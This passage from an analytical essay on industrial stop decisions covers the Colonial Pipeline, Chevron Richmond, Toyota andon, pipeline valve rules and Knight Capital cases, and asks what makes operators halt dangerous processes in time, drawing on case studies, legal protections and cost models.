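The staff knew that criminals had reached the company's business computers, but not whether the malicious software had reached, or could reach, the separate computers that controlled the pipeline. They stopped the pipeline partly to keep the software from spreading to those computers. Investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had got into the pipeline controls. The halt may therefore have been needless in the sense used here, but nobody can be sure that the software wouldn't have spread if the pipeline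 had kept running.

Stopping the pipeline was costly, and Colonial did not begin to restart it until 12 May. The attack affected 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel supply, raised petrol prices and led to shortages at filling stations, according to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*. Peters (2021), who chaired the Senate committee that questioned Blount, said in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* that the shortages and higher prices had disrupted the lives of millions of people. Colonial lost revenue too, but drivers and businesses that had no part in the decision bore much of the cost. Colonial also paid the attackers a ransom of $4.4 million, of which federal officials recovered $2.3 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The ransom was a cost of the attack, and Colonial might have paid it even without stopping the pipeline.

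CNN reported at the time that the attack had disabled Colonial's billing system and that this contributed to the shutdown. This complicates the contrast with the other cases, because a company that can't bill for the fuel it delivers loses less by stopping. Blount testified that Colonial shut down to contain the attack. A chief executive facing hostile questions had good reason to prefer that explanation, but both explanations could be true.

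Later criticism was mostly about preparation. Members of Congress asked Blount why Colonial had repeatedly put off voluntary security reviews by the Transportation Security Administration. In May 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial's inadequate planning for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand had contributed to the disruption. It had inspected Colonial in 2020, before the attack. The regulator did not object to the supervisor's decision to stop, but its complaint suggests that the halt could have disrupted the public less, because a company that has rehearsed a manual restart can resume deliveries sooner.

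### Not seeing the danger, or not wanting to pay

| Case | Who could halt | What they knew | Main cost of a halt | When they halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claymore and Tartan | The manager of each platform | Piper Alpha was on fire, but not how badly | Delayed oil production | About 60 and 40 minutes after the explosion |
| Ohio grid | FirstEnergy's operators | Very little until about 3:46 pm | Power cuts for customers around Cleveland and Akron | Never |
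| Marshall | Enbridge's control-room staff | Repeated alarms, which they misread | Delayed deliveries on a line that was already stopped | Over 17 hours after the rupture, following two restarts |
| Colonial | Any employee, by company policy | Criminals were in the business computers and possibly the pipeline controls | Fuel shortages and lost revenue | Just over an hour after finding the note |

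One way to judge whether ignorance delayed a halt is to look at what people did once they understood the danger. At Marshall, the staff isolated the broken section after a caller told them about the oil, so ignorance is a good explanation for the previous 17 hours. The managers of Claymore and Tartan kept producing for some time after they heard about the fire. They may not have realised that their own oil was feeding it, but they knew enough to consider a halt and chose to wait. The Ohio case is unclear, because the operators never fully understood the situation before the grid collapsed.

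A manager who waits for orders, as the platform managers did, may see a danger and be willing to lose an hour's production, yet believe that the decision belongs to someone else. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a manager has formal authority but leaves the decision to a superior. This is especially dangerous when the superior knows even less, or when the accident has cut the telephone line.

The Colonial shutdown is hard to explain if people are slow to stop simply because stopping is expensive. It probably cost more than any of the halts that people in the other three cases delayed or never ordered, yet staff completed it little more than an hour after finding the ransom note. The decision depends on what the person making it personally stands to lose by halting, which may have been little at Colonial. A supervisor with explicit permission and a ransom note would have had little trouble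 justifying the halt, but would almost certainly have had to answer for any damage after ignoring the note. In the model described earlier, having little to lose by halting and a high chance of blame for carrying on both lower the operator's stopping threshold.

But the ransom note was also much easier to understand than an alarm for low pipeline pressure, which can have several harmless causes. Colonial's staff had a clear signal, recognised authority and relevant training, so this single case can't show which of these made them stop. Enbridge's rule was stricter on paper, because it required a halt where Colonial's policy only permitted one. It failed mainly because nobody in the control room accepted that the condition for a halt had occurred.

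Reluctance may also have influenced what the staff believed in the Marshall case, as it may have with the pilots who landed. The records show that the staff believed the problem was column separation, but not how readily they would have believed it if that diagnosis had been the more troublesome one.

### Inquiries begin with an accident

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries mostly examine missed stops. They don't investigate the times a platform manager halted production because of a small fire on a neighbouring platform, or the hundreds of times a pipeline operator correctly attributed an alarm to column separation. The fact that three of these four halts came late therefore can't be used to estimate how often halts come late.

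The missing cases also affect how reasonable a decision looks. Suppose that a control room receives 500 alarms that resemble column separation, and that one of them comes from a leak. An operator who always assumes column separation will be right 499 times, and an inquiry will examine the other one. The assumption can still be a bad policy. If each stop and line check costs $100,000, responding to all 500 alarms this way would cost $50 million, far less than the $767 million cleanup at Marshall. But the operator would experience 499 needless stops, possibly over many years, to catch one leak.

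Lord Cullen, speaking 30 years after the Piper Alpha disaster, remarked on how often signs of danger had preceded major accidents. His observation is a good reason to investigate warnings, but learning how often similar signs aren't followed by an accident would require studying warnings in plants that didn't have accidents.

Hindsight also makes the correct interpretation seem more obvious than it was. Hersman compared Enbridge's poor handling of the rupture to the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent films, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012). The staff in Edmonton made serious mistakes and broke their own rule. But Hersman knew that the pipe had burst and could therefore pick out the alarms that pointed to it. A fairer test of the staff's judgement would be to give operators elsewhere the same readings, mixed with readings from real column separations, and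 see how many restart the line.

The Colonial case became public for a different reason. Congress held hearings because the attack and the shutdown caused fuel shortages, and Blount's account was not tested by anything like the NTSB's reconstruction of events at Marshall. If the supervisor had stopped a small pipeline for an hour and found nothing wrong, the decision would probably have left no public record.

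## Can the cost be taken off the person who stops?

Colonial's supervisor had explicit permission to stop the pipeline and a ransom note to justify it. Most people who notice a fault have weaker evidence and more to lose. Toyota designed its assembly lines so that a worker who suspects a problem can call for help at almost no personal risk, and the line stops only if the help comes too late. Safety law lets workers refuse dangerous tasks and forbids employers to punish them for it. Toyota's method reduces the risk to workers in advance, whereas a worker who relies on the law may lose pay or a job and then have to try to win it back.

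### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

The andon cord is named after the Japanese word for a lamp. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, the cord hangs within workers' reach, and either the cord or a machine sensor can light a workstation's number on an overhead signboard.

Suppose a worker finds that a seat-belt bolt won't tighten. Pulling a cord sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, but the line keeps moving. The team leader sees a number on the board and must come at once. If they fix the bolt in time, a second pull turns the light green again and the line never stops. If they can't, the line halts when the car reaches a fixed position at the end of the work cycle. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, puts the time between the first pull and the halt at about 5 to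 30 seconds.

The worker therefore only has to decide whether they need help, not whether a loose bolt justifies stopping a car factory. Once the leader arrives, the two share the judgement, and the line can stop without either of them having to order it.

The Toyota line also stops if nobody responds to a call, so a team leader who ignores one will soon have to explain the stoppage. By contrast, a British train between stations keeps running if the driver doesn't respond to a passenger's alarm.

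Waiting for the fixed position also limits the damage from a halt. Interrupting workers halfway through fitting a part could cause new faults, but at the fixed position everyone along the line is between tasks. The line is divided into segments, with stocks of cars between them that last up to about ten minutes, so a short stop in one segment needn't affect the next. Restarting still takes time because the stations can't all start at once.

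Suppose workers pull the cord 2,000 times a week and each halt lasts one minute. If every pull stopped a segment, the plant would lose about 33 hours of segment time a week. If leaders solved 95 per cent of the problems before the work reached the fixed position, the plant would lose only 100 minutes.

All of this depends on a leader who is close by and free to come. Toyota's booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), describes the supervisor rushing to the station shown on the signboard, so the leader can't spend every second making parts. When there are no calls, the leader is supposed to investigate earlier ones and prevent them from recurring, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026). The company shares the cost of stopping by paying people to be available to respond, so a worker who finds a fault doesn't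 have to deal with it alone.

### Plants that copied the cord

In 2007, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, according to the BBC article *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, had similar cords but pulled them twice a week. The article attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

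The exact rate at Georgetown is uncertain. Gemba Academy, a training company, took a figure of 5,000 pulls a day from the plant's virtual tour. Over a five-day week, that would be more than twelve times the other figure. The two may come from different years or count different things. Workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts or need a hand, so neither figure measures how often they saw something dangerous. But even the lower figure is a thousand times Ford's, and a brand-new Ford plant is very unlikely to have had one-thousandth as many problems.

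Liker told Mark Graban of Lean Blog that, besides installing cords, Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and created team leaders to answer the calls. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would be compared with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and that the role might be eliminated if it didn't prove its value. Liker thought the approach would have worked with more time but couldn't prove it. The finance department's request was reasonable in itself, since the leaders' wages were a real expense. But the faults they prevented were much harder to count than their wages, as is true of the accidents prevented by any halt.

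General Motors had the chance to learn from Toyota directly in 1984, when the two companies opened a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), in Fremont, California. GM had closed the plant there two years earlier after a long history of strikes, absenteeism and poor quality. NUMMI recruited most of its first workers from the old workforce and recognised the same union. John Shook, who helped Toyota set up the venture, writes in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that some GM managers doubted it was wise to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that the workers would have an obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem. Within a year, according to Shook, the plant's quality had gone from GM's worst to its best, and absenteeism had fallen from more than 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

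Because so many of the workers were the same, the old plant's problems can't have been due mainly to their character. But the cord was only one of many changes. NUMMI also brought in new managers, sent workers to Japan for training, organised them into small teams and promised to avoid layoffs unless the company's survival was at risk. That promise may have made workers much more willing to stop the line, because they had less to fear from an annoyed supervisor if their jobs felt secure. The workers had also just seen the plant close, which gave them a strong reason to make the new one succeed.

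GM found the system hard to transfer. Its Van Nuys plant, near Los Angeles, adopted teams in 1987, but the change divided the workforce, and GM closed the plant in 1992. Car plants close for many reasons, so this case is weak evidence about the cord.

Amazon adapted the idea to online shopping. Marc Onetto, Amazon's former head of worldwide operations, explained in *When Toyota met e-commerce* (2014) that customer-service agents can take a product off the website when customers keep reporting the same defect, and it stays off until someone has dealt with the cause. Agents are well placed to notice such a defect because they hear the complaints directly. The halt affects one product and is much easier to reverse than a factory shutdown. But a small firm that sells mainly that product could lose most of its income while Amazon investigates, so an arrangement that protects the agent may leave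 an outside seller to pay for a needless halt.

None of these comparisons is a controlled test of the cord. The controlled evidence that people are more willing to act when it costs them less comes from laboratory games such as Kopányi-Peuker's, where the effect was clear only in groups of three. The examples from car plants are consistent with this, but in each of them management, training and job security varied along with the burden on the worker who pulled the cord.

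Besides mistrust, copies can fail simply because no one answers the warning. Graban has seen hospitals introduce a "stop the line" procedure for patient safety that sends the warning to an email inbox, or to a telephone that sometimes goes to voicemail. A nurse who uses it and hears nothing back has taken a risk for no result, and is unlikely to use it again.

### The right to refuse dangerous work

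Workers who don't have a team leader like Toyota's may have to rely on the law. In July 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen and died less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift, and both received written reprimands.

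The government sued on their behalf, and in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them. The regulation covers a worker who reasonably fears death or serious injury and reasonably believes there is no less drastic alternative to refusing the work. A worker who had time to call an inspector might therefore lose protection by refusing first. The worker also has to judge on the spot what a court will later consider reasonable.

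The protection is narrower than a power to halt. As the US Supreme Court emphasised, workers may avoid the danger but cannot order the employer to correct it. Employers also don't have to pay them for the time they refuse to work, according to *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), a review published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. At $30 an hour, six unpaid hours would cost a worker $180. That loss is trivial compared with a fatal fall, but it matters to a worker who thinks there is probably no danger.

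The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work (89/391/EEC) says that workers who leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not suffer any disadvantage. It gives the same protection to a worker who can't reach a supervisor and takes appropriate steps to avert serious and imminent danger to themselves or others, unless they acted carelessly or negligently. Those steps could presumably include switching off a machine. Member states decide the details in national law. France, for example, forbids employers to dock the pay of workers who had reasonable grounds to withdraw.

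American workers may be safer if they refuse together, because federal labour law protects employees who act jointly over working conditions, even without a union. Open Casebook's *Rights to refuse dangerous work and the NLRA* gives the example of seven aluminium workers who went home in January 1959 because their workplace was extremely cold. The company fired them, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1962. They didn't have to show that the cold might kill them. Acting together also divides the blame, but people facing an immediate danger may not have time to talk first.

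### How often complaints succeed

A US worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain under the main federal safety law, according to Mondaq. The federal safety agency, OSHA, first checks whether the complaint qualifies. It then asks the employer for a response, lets the worker reply, and may interview witnesses or arrange mediation, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe the worker, government lawyers decide whether to sue.

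Figures from OSHA show how these cases end.

| Outcome of retaliation complaints under the main safety law | Fiscal years 2018–2023 | Share | Fiscal year 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 105 | 0.8% | 12 | 0.4% |
| Settled | 3,443 | 27% | 675 | 25% |
| Dismissed | 6,966 | 54% | 1,550 | 58% |
| Withdrawn | 2,443 | 19% | 451 | 17% |
| Total | 12,957 | | 2,688 | |

So just over a quarter of complaints brought the worker a settlement or a finding in their favour. These figures cover all retaliation complaints under the safety law, including those from workers who reported an injury or called an inspector, so the success rate for people who refused to work could be higher or lower. Some dismissed complaints surely had no merit, but a settlement may be much smaller than the pay the worker lost. The figures also leave out everyone who was punished and never complained.

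On the generous assumption that each successful worker recovers everything and the rest recover nothing, the law removes about a quarter of the expected loss from retaliation. In the earlier worked example, that would lower the operator's stopping threshold only from 21 to 17 per cent. The law may do more good by deterring managers from retaliating, but complaint counts don't measure how often that happens.

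Investigators' caseloads have also grown. The number of full-time OSHA staff working on retaliation fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey, which advises employers. New cases under all the laws they enforce rose from 3,243 to 3,352, so the number per employee went from about 22 to 29. A worker who has been fired needs a decision before their savings run out, and heavier caseloads make that less likely.

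### The Chevron refinery fire at Richmond

At about 3:50 pm on 6 August 2012, an operator at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle under a pipe in the crude oil unit. The pipe was dripping about 40 times a minute. It carried light gas oil, near the temperature at which the oil ignites by itself in air, and nobody could isolate it while the unit was running. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not issue fines, reconstructs what followed in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

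The operator's supervisors thought the leak was serious but not bad enough for a shutdown. Over the next two and a half hours about 40 employees gathered at the scene. Inspectors told them that recent measurements showed the pipe was thick enough to last until 2016. That was wrong for the leaking section, which had corroded much faster than its neighbours because its steel contained very little silicon. At about 5 pm the shift team leader had the flow into the pipe reduced.

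The group then decided to remove the insulation to find the leak, so they could choose between repairing the pipe and shutting down the unit. Firefighters pulled at the insulation with a hooked pole, but the pipe moved, so contractors built a scaffold underneath it. When firefighters climbed up and began cutting, oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet away. They put out the fire and used hoses to knock off more insulation. The leak got much worse, and managers finally decided to shut down.

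By then it was too late. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen got out just before it ignited at 6:33, and the nineteenth, a firefighter in full protective clothing, escaped through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

Shutting down the unit takes hours, so a shutdown ordered at four o'clock might not have been complete by 6:33. But the order would have removed the main reason for stripping insulation from a leaking pipe while it was in use, and the firefighters could have kept everyone else well away.

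Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority and responsibility to stop unsafe work. Several people at the scene were uncomfortable with what was happening, and some recommended a shutdown, but none formally used that authority. One told investigators they gave an opinion, then walked away and left the decision to the head operator. Another asked whether the group should stop and reconsider. A manager replied that it was an emergency and the work had to be done immediately. The employee gave up, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

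That is unusually direct evidence that the personal cost of stopping kept somebody quiet during a real emergency, but it comes from one person out of about 40. The other employee's explanation resembles that of the platform managers near Piper Alpha, who thought the decision was someone else's. The inspectors' mistaken reassurance must also have made a shutdown seem less urgent to everyone.

### Warnings in the refinery's own surveys

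Chevron had reason to know that some employees were reluctant to stop work. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics at Richmond, 95 per cent said they would like to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 per cent said they would do it. The share who thought stopping unsafe work could get people into trouble rose from 7 per cent in 2008 to 12 per cent in 2010. In both years, about 40 per cent thought people would stop work and know they would be backed up.

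The Board also reported that the share of managers and engineers willing to stop anyone's unsafe work fell from 77 to 64 per cent, a drop it called statistically significant. This drop is more likely to be due to chance than the increase in operators and mechanics who expected trouble. Only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008 and 139 in 2010, and a standard comparison of two samples that size would show a gap this large by chance about one time in nine.

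The Board suggested that the refinery might have prevented the rupture if it had acted on its surveys, which also showed concern about maintenance. That seems optimistic if only stop-work authority had improved. The pipe was already dangerously thin, and even workers confident about halting a job would have needed a reason to suspect it before the leak appeared.

### What the Chemical Safety Board said about stop-work programmes

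The Board found that Chevron employees at Richmond had successfully stopped work over missing protective equipment, skipped steps in a procedure and bad weather. Stopping while a worker fetches a harness delays a job by a few minutes, and everyone can see what was wrong. Employees had much more difficulty stopping work over leaks and other process problems, especially where someone might have to shut down a unit. The Board did not conclude that Chevron should simply have encouraged people to be braver.

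Its main objection was that a stop-work programme relies on an individual to disagree with a group during an emergency, when the pressure to finish is greatest. The Board had made a similar point after a fire killed four workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in nearby Martinez in 1999. Tosco's managers argued that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The Board answered that good planning prevents accidents more effectively, because once a job is under way, a worker may have to contradict a supervisor while contractors stand idle at the company's expense.

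The Board therefore advised companies not to count stop-work authority as a safeguard. It preferred written criteria, agreed in advance, for when a leak requires a shutdown. Chevron adopted such a protocol after the fire, and the Board judged that the protocol would require a shutdown for a similar leak.

This is a convincing argument against relying on stop-work authority, but workers still need it. Whoever writes the criteria will miss some dangers, and a worker who notices one needs a way to stop the job.

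### California's answer

California's 2017 refinery rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown but leaves the order to the qualified operator in charge. This takes some of the burden off the employee, who doesn't have to take responsibility for the halt, and moves much of it to the operator. But the operator can point to a documented recommendation if the halt turns out to be needless. An operator who declined a recommendation that turned out to be right would also find it harder to claim ignorance.

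The California Department of Industrial Relations also requires refineries to let employees and contractors' staff report hazards anonymously, and to answer written reports within 30 days. This protects people who notice a corroding pipe months before it fails, but it doesn't help someone facing a leak that needs immediate action. Refineries must also assess their safety culture at least every five years, including whether their bonuses discourage people from reporting hazards.

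The Chemical Safety Board had wanted workers and their representatives to have the authority to stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator intervened. California's narrower version reduces the risk of a badly sequenced shutdown, but it lets the operator decline a recommendation to shut down, whereas Toyota's line stops if nobody solves the problem in time.

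It is hard to tell how well the rule works. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports significant safety improvements at the state's refineries but also continuing significant upsets. The rule changed many things besides stop-work procedures, including inspections and hazard analysis, so any improvement could have come from those. The regulator can ask refineries for their records of recommendations and shutdowns, so it could count how often operators decline a recommendation and check what happened next.

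The state has since proposed amendments, following lawsuits an industry association filed in 2019. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) would add that nothing in the section on employee participation requires an employer to accept the recommendations of employee representatives. This may change little for shutdowns, which were always the operator's decision. It could still discourage people from making recommendations if they take it to mean that nobody has to listen. A bill in the California Legislature, SB 966, would put into statute the powers to refuse a task, recommend a shutdown and order a shutdown, so that the regulator could not remove them by amending its own rule.

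### What protection cannot reach

Legal protection works best against punishments that leave a record, such as a dismissal or a written reprimand. A supervisor can also punish a worker for a halt with worse shifts, less overtime or a lukewarm reference. The worker would have to show that the halt was the reason, and the supervisor will usually have another explanation.

Contractors are especially exposed. Whatever rights California's rule gives their employees, a refinery's managers can choose another firm next time if a contractor annoys them, and the contractor's manager knows this. The scaffold builders at Richmond worked directly under the leaking pipe at the request of the company paying for the scaffold.

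Some of the cost comes from colleagues rather than employers. The Chemical Safety Board cites a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a consultancy, of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services. They said they intervened in only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts they saw, because the other person might become angry or defensive and because speaking up probably wouldn't work. A ban on retaliation by employers doesn't stop a colleague from getting irritated. Toyota's cord may help, since the worker calls a leader whose job is to come, instead of telling a colleague to stop.

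Removing the cost can also create too many halts, as the earlier model predicted, though there is little direct evidence of this in workplaces. Most of the thousands of cord pulls at Toyota don't stop the line, so their number alone doesn't show overuse. The practical limit is how many calls the leader can answer. If each call takes one minute and calls arrive at random, a leader who gets six calls an hour is busy a tenth of the time, so about one call in ten has to wait. At 30 calls an hour, about half have to wait, and in many of those cases the work will reach the fixed position and the line will stop. Liker and Meier therefore advise companies to make a process stable, and to have leaders in place, before they install a cord.

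A refinery can't copy the cord directly, because it has no fixed position a few seconds away where it can safely pause. But it could make calling for help as easy as the cord does. An employee at Richmond who doubted the plan might have been more willing to call an independent engineer than to stop the job in front of 40 colleagues. That engineer would have the authority to order a shutdown and no part in the repair. The refinery would have to pay for the engineer to be on call every day, whether or not anyone needed one.

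## Do time limits and automatic triggers bring earlier stops?

If a refinery decides in advance which leaks require a shutdown, its staff don't have to argue about it during a leak. A response-time duty adds a deadline by requiring someone, within a fixed time after a defined signal, to show that nothing is wrong or halt the process. An automatic trip halts the process without a human decision. Deadlines and automatic trips can both bring earlier stops, but a deadline may achieve little if it starts only when somebody accepts that there is an emergency, as it does under the main US pipeline rule.

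### What a deadline changes

A deadline shifts the burden of explanation from the operator who halts a process to the one who keeps it running after time runs out. In the earlier worked example, the operator wouldn't halt until the chance of an accident passed 21 per cent. Suppose that nobody criticises a halt the rule required, so the operator suffers nothing extra for a needless one (*a* = 0), and that every missed deadline appears in the control-room log, so blame after an accident is certain (*d* = 1). The threshold then falls to *c/B*, or 2.5 per cent, with no change in the penalty. Both assumptions are optimistic, since managers may still grumble about a lost shift.

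There is also a good reason to limit the time for checking an alarm, apart from blame. Staff can explain most false alarms if they have long enough, but they shouldn't be able to explain away a real leak. The longer an alarm goes unexplained, the more likely it is to be real. If a fraction *p* of alarms are real and each minute of checking has a chance *s* of explaining a false one, the chance that an alarm is real after *t* unexplained minutes is

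*p(t) = p / (p + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^t)*

One more minute of checking might save the cost of a halt, *C*, but if the leak is real it adds a minute's damage, *h*. Halting becomes the better choice when

*p(t)·h > (1 − p(t))·s·C*

Suppose 2 per cent of alarms are real, each minute of checking has a 10 per cent chance of explaining a false one, a halt costs $100,000 and a leak does $50,000 of damage a minute. At the start, another minute of checking saves $9,800 on average and risks $1,000, so checking is well worthwhile. If the alarm is still unexplained after 10 minutes, the chance of a real leak is 5.5 per cent, and after 20 it is 14 per cent. At about 22 minutes the chance passes one in six, and the operator should halt because another minute would then risk more than it saves. If the leak did $5 million of damage a minute, the operator should halt immediately.

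The right deadline therefore depends on how fast the damage grows and how quickly staff can check. The calculation also assumes that staff stop checking only when they find the correct explanation, but Enbridge's staff at Marshall settled on a wrong one.

### The US pipeline rule

On 9 September 2010, less than seven weeks after the Marshall rupture, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline burst and exploded in San Bruno, California. Eight people died and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The following times come from *Pipeline Safety* (2022), in which the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), explains its later rule. The pipe burst at 6:11 pm, and someone called the emergency number within a minute. PG&E's crew reached the first valve at 7:20, and the company confirmed the failure at 7:25. It finished isolating the broken section at 7:46,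 after gas had fed the fire for 95 minutes.

Congress responded in 2011 by ordering the regulator, PHMSA, to require automatic or remote-controlled valves on new and fully replaced pipelines. In 2020 PHMSA proposed giving companies 10 minutes to identify a rupture and another 40 to close the valves. Northern Natural Gas, a pipeline company, wanted 60 minutes for both steps together, because hasty closures could leave homes without heat. A pipeline safety group thought 40 minutes was too long, since some companies assumed in their own spill plans that they could isolate a failure in 15.

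Two advisory committees then unanimously recommended dropping the 10-minute limit for identifying a rupture and cutting the limit for closing the valves to 30 minutes. PHMSA accepted this compromise, although it believed companies could identify a rupture within 10 minutes using existing technology. The final rule therefore sets no fixed limit on how long a company may take to decide that it needs to close the valves.

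The rule's warning signs include an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10 per cent within 15 minutes, according to the text carried in February 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. The company must then follow its written procedures to establish whether the pipe has burst, and the 30 minutes begin only when it concludes that it has. The equivalent section for oil pipelines, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in 2024, has a circular deadline, requiring companies to identify a rupture within 30 minutes of identifying it.

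Whether a company has met this deadline could depend on what counts as identification. If it means the company's own confirmation, PG&E would have complied, because only 21 minutes passed between 7:25 and 7:46. So would Enbridge, which took more than 17 hours to accept that its pipe had burst but then isolated it immediately. But elsewhere in the same document, PHMSA treats early readings from PG&E's instruments as identification, which would make PG&E's response much too slow.

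PHMSA worried that delays like those at Marshall and San Bruno could happen again, and considered starting the time limit at the first warning sign. It decided against this because the rule had already taken more than a decade and the change would have delayed it further, but it left the option open for later. For now, companies must identify ruptures "as soon as practicable". PHMSA also expects their procedures not to require an on-site check when several instruments indicate a rupture, or when a police officer or firefighter reports one.

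The rule is stricter about leaving a valve open after the 30 minutes, which a company may do only if it has already shown PHMSA that closing that valve would endanger the public and has agreed with local emergency services that leaving it open is safe. The company therefore has to make its case before any emergency, when there is time to examine it.

The valve requirement covers new lines at least six inches across and replacements of two miles or more within a five-mile stretch, so it doesn't apply to most existing pipelines. In April 2026, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) proposed giving companies 90 days instead of 14 to get the valves working after a new line enters service. The proposal would not change the 30-minute limit.

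### Do faster valves mean faster halts?

The best available evidence compares types of valve rather than the periods before and after the rule. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) uses reports of significant incidents between 2010 and 2022 to examine the time between identifying a release and closing the valves on both sides of it.

| Pipeline and valves | Incidents | Time to close |
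|---|---|---|
| Gas, manual (in four cases the report named only one valve) | 21 | 4 hours 43 minutes on average |
| Gas, automatic or remote-control | 2 | 17 and 50 minutes |
| Oil and other liquids, manual | 8 | 97 minutes on average |
| Oil and other liquids, remote-control | 15 | 30 minutes on average |
| Oil and other liquids, automatic | 3 | 34 minutes on average |

In populated and other sensitive areas, gas incidents isolated with manual valves released 113 times as much gas as those isolated with remote-control valves. The National Academies cautioned that this figure may be distorted, because only four incidents involved remote-control valves. A large difference is plausible, since somebody has to drive to a manual valve. But companies may have put the better valves on lines that they already watched more closely, and manual valves may also be more common in remote places.

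An average of 30 minutes also means some remote closures took longer than the rule now allows, even though pressing a button should take seconds. The deadline could speed up such closures by discouraging people from seeking one more opinion before they act. A proper before-and-after comparison may take years, because the rule applies only to new and replaced pipe. PHMSA estimated the rule's cost at about $5.9 million a year but did not quantify its benefits.

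### Power grids and websites

North America's power grid had a 30-minute limit before the 2003 blackout, and FirstEnergy broke it without noticing. Compliance was voluntary then, but the standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Some grid limits mark the point beyond which one failure could set off others across a wide area. Under TOP-001, the standard for transmission operators, a company may not let the grid exceed these limits for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes.

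Staying within a limit may require cutting off customers. An early version of TOP-001 gave transmission operators "clear decision-making authority" to take whatever action was needed. Later versions require them to act, either directly or by instructing others, who must obey unless that would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. This duty falls on the company, so a shift operator's authority in practice still depends on whether managers let them cut off customers without calling first.

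A thirty-minute deadline can also be too long. On 8 September 2011, a high-voltage line failed in Arizona, and 11 minutes later much of the Southwest had lost power, including all of San Diego. A company could still have had time left under the deadline when the power failed. Major blackouts are rare, and after 2003 the industry changed its training, software and tree-cutting as well as its enforcement, so it is very hard to tell what the deadline alone has achieved.

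The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of May 2025, starts its time limit much earlier in the process. It covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI-made fakes. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Because the limit runs from the request, a platform can't gain time by being slow to recognise the problem.

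The Act also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material is lawful. A platform therefore risks almost nothing by removing material needlessly, but the Federal Trade Commission can take action against it if it misses a required removal. That should produce quick removals, but it gives platforms little reason to question a doubtful request. A mistaken removal harms the person who posted the lawful picture, and the Act doesn't give them a way to appeal. It is too early for good evidence on how much faster platforms now remove images, or how many lawful ones they take down by mistake.

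### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even a five-minute deadline would have been expensive at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

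The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to the market. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the share counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

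In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When orders for the new programme reached that server, they started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

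That server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. It produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop new orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

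Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

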